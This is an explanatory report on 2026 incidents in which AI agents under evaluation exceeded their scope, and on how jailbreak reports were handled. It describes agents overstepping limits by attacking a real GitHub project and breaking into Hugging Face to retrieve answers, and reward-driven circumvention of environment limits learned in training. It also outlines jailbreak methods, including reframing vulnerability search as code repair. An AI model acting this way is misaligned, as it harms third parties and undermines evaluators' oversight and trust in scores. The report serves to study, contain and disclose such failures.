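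Training helps explain why some models used the opening and others didn't. In AISI's tests, unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. These runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online.

Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up in which Anthropic replayed part of the July test from a chosen point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These figures don't measure how often each model would reach that point by itself. But the models faced similar conditions with the usual safeguards off, so the missing safeguards can't explain the difference.

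Kumari also reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In July, Anthropic had attributed its own incidents mainly to faulty setup, since the models believed they were in a simulation. That explanation fits many of the runs at Irregular, but it doesn't account for a model that continues after being told the truth.

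OpenAI found a likely source of such behaviour in its own training. Some training tasks lacked the tools an agent needed to complete them. Agents that got round the limits of their environment sometimes earned a reward for finishing, which made them more likely to try it again. This kind of probing increased over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. Restoring refusals before the July test would not have removed this learned tendency.

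### Does stricter containment understate what models can do?

Testers have a good reason to turn off classifiers, since they learn little about an agent's ability when it is blocked. Irregular makes a similar case for internet access, arguing that some scenarios are unrealistic without it and that an unrealistic test could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it looks.

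These arguments apply to safeguards that stop the model from doing the assigned task, but not to a monitor that pauses the run when an agent goes outside its scope. Such a monitor doesn't affect the score as long as the agent does what the test is meant to measure. Once the agent leaves that scope, the score has already lost much of its meaning. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit flaws themselves, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers. Counting those answers as successes would have overstated the models' ability to exploit flaws.

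Telling an agent which systems are off limits probably doesn't make an evaluation much less accurate either. Companies that hire security testers also tell them what they may attack, and nobody thinks this hides the testers' skill. Anthropic now believes clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its own cases.

An attacker can search for recent information, download unusual tools and deceive strangers, so a test without internet access will miss some of what a model could do. But AISI wanted its agents to have internet access mainly so they could download tools, and a list of approved download sites would meet most of that need. The institute already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations. For looking up information, a stored copy of relevant web pages can replace much of the live internet.

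Deceiving people is the hardest ability to test in this way. A simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, so testers may have to recruit people who agree to take part. If they can't, they should report that they didn't measure the ability. An incomplete result is better than using strangers as test subjects, and the developer can assume the model is able to deceive people when deciding whether to release it.

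### What testers should settle before and during a run

The cases at Irregular show why the developer and the contractor need a written authorisation that both have approved. It should list the machines that agents may attack, state whether the agents have internet access and what they may use it for, and cover any safeguards that are off. A person can check "Internet access: none" in a minute by trying to open a public website from inside the test. A developer can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on anyone else's, so the document should forbid every address it doesn't list.

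Since August, all the parties have promised improvements, most of which are still plans. OpenAI said on August 4 that it would review how it agrees on scope and internet access with outside testers. Irregular plans to document each setup more clearly with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run, because someone may register a matching domain after the test is designed. AISI now requires a specific justification for any internet access.

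Containment has to hold even if the agent tries to get out, as AISI explicitly concludes. For tests like OpenAI's, this means assuming that agents will find a flaw in any single barrier. OpenAI now runs high-risk work in virtual machines (simulated computers separated from the real one) behind two independent layers of network controls, and is limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations. These are the most substantial changes any of the five organisations has described, though outsiders can't yet tell how well they work.

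Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution within its scope and give agents a way to stop when they are stuck. This need isn't limited to ExploitGym, since in two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real companies after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. A test needs hard tasks to measure improvement, so testers can't delete every task that models fail. They can instead ask a specialist to solve each task first, and accept "I can't find a permitted way to do this" as a valid end to a run. Some agents might give up too early, so testers could require a minimum amount of work before accepting that answer.

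AISI is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI plans to train models to be more honest about possible failures, but its plan doesn't include a similar check on its evaluations or an option to give up.

OpenAI's June alert shows why a named person should be able to stop a run and know when to do so. The company's staff could have intervened two weeks before the break-in, but nothing required them to. Under its new rules, monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions send the most serious alerts to staff at any hour, and those staff can end an experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Anyone who wants to continue therefore has to show that the alert is false, which should also have been required on June 27.

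The rule still depends on somebody responding. OpenAI was working on a system to shut a test down automatically if nobody responded, and on a tool for halting evaluations across the company. Until those work, a large test should run only while a person with authority to stop it is on duty. Somebody also has to notice the problem before the test can be stopped. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind what models can do, even though laboratories moved quickly to tighten containment. AISI is introducing live monitoring of its evaluations, and Anthropic said it would expand its own. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training and made organisational changes.

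Notification of outside parties improved least. Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24 and wrote to the affected organisations three days later. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. AISI contained its incident on July 28 but didn't tell OpenAI until August 3 that an OpenAI model was involved. In its plan, OpenAI says only that a future protocol will cover notifying affected parties "where appropriate". None of these three organisations has included a deadline for such notices in its published lessons.

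Notifying the affected company within one day of the first credible evidence would be reasonable. Unlike publication of a jailbreak, this notice can't wait for a fix, because the company itself has to act, by changing passwords or checking its records, and it can't start until it knows. The first message can be short: "Agents in our test may have entered your systems between April 10 and April 12. We are still investigating, and this person can answer questions at any time." If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the company will have lost a few hours of work.

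## Jailbreaks that were reported, and what followed

A developer that hears about a jailbreak has some room to decide what to do, unlike a company whose systems an agent has entered. Developers and governments have made very different decisions. In the best-documented cases, who received the report seems to have mattered more than the severity of the jailbreak, which explains little of the difference.

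### The 2023 disclosure

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand. Zou and colleagues used software to search for them on open-weight models, and found that many also worked on hosted models, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

Before publishing "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" in 2023, Zou and colleagues told the companies that ran the hosted models about their technique. They then released the paper with working code. They argued for full disclosure because the technique was easy to carry out, similar ones were already in print, and any determined team could have discovered it. They expected the examples in the paper to stop working but did not know whether anyone could solve the underlying problem.

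The private warning protected users less than it would have with an ordinary software flaw, because a company could block the printed examples but anyone with the code could generate new ones. The argument that others would have discovered the technique resembles the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, that another group will soon publish the same thing. A better argument for releasing the code is that developers and academics could use it to test defences.

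Nearly three years later, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack. He pointed to the classifiers the company had described that January. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that testers made 198,000 attempts against those defences over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This was real progress, but it came from adding classifiers around the model, whose own refusal could still fail.

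The defenders did not stay ahead for long. In February 2026 AISI developed a stronger automated attack that works on hosted models, and in April it needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### How Amazon's finding reached the government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company's classifiers were supposed to keep the public from using the model's unusual hacking ability. A small group of trusted organisations received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

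By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. However, Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear when Amazon first made contact or why it was testing the model. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion, which may explain the testing.

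Herrera and Nolan base their account of what happened next on two people familiar with Amazon. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak that Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

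Amazon has said little publicly beyond stating that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

### Two accounts of June 12

Most of what is known about the next day comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. The main exception is David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The table sets out both sides' own accounts and also draws on Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

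| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to honour a new executive order on AI and security | The government explicitly approved the release |
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | Dangerous hacking abilities | A few minor flaws that other public models can also find |
| What did officials ask for? | A fix or a withdrawal, over hours of calls | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, in a 1 p.m. call that gave no details of the threat |
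| How did Anthropic respond? | It dismissed the problem and refused to act | It never refused to fix anything |

The last row may be less contradictory than it looks. In its statement that evening, Anthropic objected to recalling a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak. The company may have refused to withdraw Fable 5 but been willing to work on a fix, and officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon would have taken this as a refusal to act.

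At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. The directive barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without the government's approval. US export rules treat giving a controlled product to a foreigner as exporting it, even within the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison's program, which sent Fable 5 a short message every minute, got its first error at 9:59 p.m.

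The government had other reasons to act besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy about which foreign organisations had received Mythos. Nolan also relays a claim from unnamed sources that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak, but nobody has published evidence for this. A similar jailbreak report about another company's model might not have had the same result.

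Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had co-written the 2023 paper. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

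As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to notify it quickly about significant jailbreaks. But the suspension gives developers a reason to tell officials as little as possible, since reporting a flaw could take a product off the market the next day. Nolan quotes a similar warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

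### What the jailbreak did

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Moussouris, gives the best outside description of Amazon's research. Moussouris, the critic of bounty secrecy, runs a security company and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her to read the research paper privately and give her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her.

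According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several more steps, partly by hand, to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software.

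In her view, this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Security staff have to be able to ask for a repair and a test that it works. But as Kahn points out, a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in someone else's code. Both are right about what the model did, but they disagree about whether a safeguard should block it.

Anthropic's two accounts also differ. On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Between those dates, iClarified (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that there was no evidence that the researchers had accessed the model's ability to write working exploits.

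The June 30 post still described the jailbreak as giving access only to routine defensive work. That is hard to reconcile with the list of blocked uses Anthropic published soon afterwards, which classes exploit development as high-risk. The demonstration may well have been trivial, but the company should have mentioned it on June 12, when it was asking the public to accept that the government had overreacted.

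Moussouris also claimed that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique, but with the drawback she predicted, since it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Tom's Hardware notes that the model can still find the same flaws, and the classifier only intercepts the request. The classifier then passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which can identify the same flaws according to Anthropic's own tests. If Opus 4.8 agrees to help, the user still gets the same information from a different model.

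### What the comparison with weaker models shows

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave almost no uplift. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 did. It also asked eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, to produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight did.

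If these results are right, anyone who wanted the outputs in Amazon's paper could have got them without Fable 5, so withdrawing the model did not prevent access to them. That is a strong argument against an emergency ban based on those outputs alone.

However, the test doesn't show what else the technique could have unlocked. The flaws in the paper were known or planted, and apparently easy, so they couldn't separate Fable 5 from a weaker model. The same technique might have let Fable 5 find flaws that Haiku 4.5 would miss in difficult code that nobody had examined before. A better test would use new and harder flaws, and compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with both Mythos 5 and the weaker models. If the jailbroken Fable 5 did nearly as well as Mythos 5 and far better than the others, the officials' concern would have been justified.

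The comparison also leaves out speed and reliability. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty attempts, even though both "could identify" it.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that about 100 security professionals supported its conclusion in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their experience with other models is relevant. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. If she was right, the others could not judge the finding itself. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.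 That assessment concerns the safeguards as a whole, not the comparison with weaker models.

### The draft severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has levels from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

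- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted finder keeps secret gets zero.

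If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is assigned level 0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The grader may then use judgement to raise that level, but never to lower it. Reasons to raise it include an output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other unfixed jailbreaks that makes them all worse.

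The scale would have given the two sides in June something specific to argue about. Anthropic's evidence indicated that Amazon's technique provided no capability gain, which would have put it at level 0. An official who disagreed would have had to name something the technique could do that other available tools couldn't.

Grading severity partly by discoverability gives finders a reason for restraint, because publishing a technique raises its grade. This could be awkward for a finder who publishes a jailbreak after the developer has left it unfixed for a year. The higher grade will partly reflect her decision, even though the developer had a year to prevent the harm.

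Adding the scores can rank a jailbreak above one that most people would worry about more. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A well-known trick that gives beginners slight help with almost any attack might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the others, for a total of 13. A secret technique that gives experts a severe new ability against one target might score 4 for capability gain, 2 for ease and 0 on the rest, for a total of 6. A grader can raise the second jailbreak's level but can't lower the first's, so developers might have to treat some fairly minor jailbreaks as emergencies.

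### Log4Shell then and now

To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic asks what grade a jailbreak should get if it makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take control of affected machines. The two columns below apply the scale's rules to this example, and the model's output is the same in both.

| Axis | December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw | Today |
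|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High: nothing else finds it | Zero: every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | Zero if the technique finds only this flaw | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the skill and effort needed | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero if a trusted finder keeps the technique secret; full score if it is public | Not scored |
| Level | Above 0, and judgement may raise it | 0 |

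The 2021 column shows why the scale needs room for judgement. A narrow, secret jailbreak could have a low total even if it had just revealed a critical flaw in software used worldwide. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one example of an output that justifies raising the level.

The drop to zero is also reasonable. Anyone can find the flaw with a scanner, so the jailbreak doesn't add to the danger for the many machines that might still be vulnerable.

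The grade depends on what other tools can do, so it needs a date and a list of the tools the grader compared. It can also fall without any improvement in safeguards. If one company releases a model that readily finds dangerous flaws, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model then scores zero. If every developer grades jailbreaks against the others' models, each jailbreak can look harmless while attackers become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same problem, accumulating marginal risk, in its discussion of model releases.

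Anthropic still labels the scale, which covers only cybersecurity, an early draft. A version for biology would be harder to apply, because testing whether other tools can give the same help may mean producing the dangerous answer several times.

### Who should do the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work. They also object to developers grading themselves, because a company that boasts about withstanding outside attacks has a reason to understate a successful one.

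The floor rule only partly meets this objection, because a developer can't argue for a lower level once the scores are totalled, but it still chooses the scores. The easiest way to get a low grade is to set capability gain to zero, which ends the scoring immediately, so that score needs an outside check more than any other. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and picked the outside expert. Its conclusion may have been correct, but the officials who doubted it had no independent result to consult.

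CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models across the industry. Testing variants would have filled the main gap in Anthropic's comparison. CNAS's four axes are similar to Anthropic's, except for "depth", which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic's draft should include depth, since an agent that keeps attacking for hours can do much more damage than one answer.

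But a government grader can have its own interests. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over a Pentagon dispute when it imposed the controls, and it didn't explain the security concern in its directive. One source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Technical staff who publish their method and the date of their comparison would be more credible than senior officials deciding over the phone. A developer could still issue its own provisional grade on the first day, so work on a fix doesn't have to wait.

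### The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, eight days after Fable 5 came back. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, quotes OpenAI's safety report on AISI's tests before the launch. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity that let the model carry out long agentic tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits, and it "often" needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary, AISI found such jailbreaks in every round of testing, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking skill intact.

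As described, AISI's jailbreaks were considerably worse than Amazon's because they were universal and covered exploit development. The release still went ahead. The US government had limited the model to a small group of vetted partners from June 26 and approved wider access on July 8.

The timing partly justifies the difference. AISI reported privately to OpenAI before the public could use the model, while Amazon's report concerned a model already on sale. OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the company retests after each fix and that it spent over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

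But blocking the known jailbreaks didn't make the next one hard to find. If testers succeed in every round, it is sensible to assume they would have succeeded in another. An independent test of the final version would have been the most useful evidence, but such a test had already been missing in an earlier case. The Decoder reports that after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring, OpenAI changed them several times, and the institute could not verify the final configuration.

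AISI had also found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch documents, cited by CNAS, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call it universal, so Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak may still be true. Anthropic disclosed the result and launched anyway, apparently without objection from the government. Three days later, the government acted on a different Fable 5 jailbreak, which apparently unlocked less.

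### Barton-Cooper's report to xAI

Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak and reported it to xAI in October 2025, but received only an automated reply. He had sent screenshots of several harmful answers to the address the company gives for safety problems. One set, partly redacted, showed what he describes as clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon.

This is his own account, and xAI's side isn't public. The company may have read the report and fixed the jailbreak without telling him. It is also unclear whether the instructions would have worked. A developer could have settled that by showing the answer to a chemist. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately should at least be told whether anyone has looked at it.

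Barton-Cooper waited ten months, far longer than any ordinary embargo, before describing the episode in his August 2026 essay with Gleave, and even then he left out the method. He could have told the public after 90 days that the safeguard had failed and that the company had not replied.

### Four reports compared

| Case | Who received the report | Time to a fix | Detail published | Consequence |
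|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Developers of the hosted models, before publication | Companies could block the examples quickly; nobody had a fix for the whole class | Full paper and working code | Years of work on defences and stronger attacks |
| Amazon on Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic and the US government | New classifier by June 30, 18 days after the directive | A general description; not the full paper | Nobody could use the model from June 12 to July 1 |
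| AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | OpenAI, before release | Before the July 9 launch, by OpenAI's account | That the jailbreaks existed and how quickly AISI found them | Release went ahead |
| Barton-Cooper on xAI's model, October 2025 | xAI's safety address | Unknown | In August 2026, the kind of answer but not the method | An automated reply |

Amazon's jailbreak appears to have been the least severe of the four, yet it had by far the largest immediate consequence. The four cases suggest that a report's effect depends heavily on what the recipient has prepared. AISI had an agreement with OpenAI, early access to the model, and OpenAI staff who were expecting its results. Barton-Cooper had only an email address to write to. Amazon could reach the Treasury secretary by phone, but the government had no settled procedure for assessing what Jassy told him. Four well-known cases can't establish a general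 rule, however, and the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic makes one of them unusual.

A finder who thinks a government should know about a jailbreak can make a bad decision less likely by trying the same requests on several other available models, including weaker ones, and attaching the results. Anthropic made this comparison in June, but officials had little reason to trust results from the company they were about to restrict, and might have believed the same results from Amazon.
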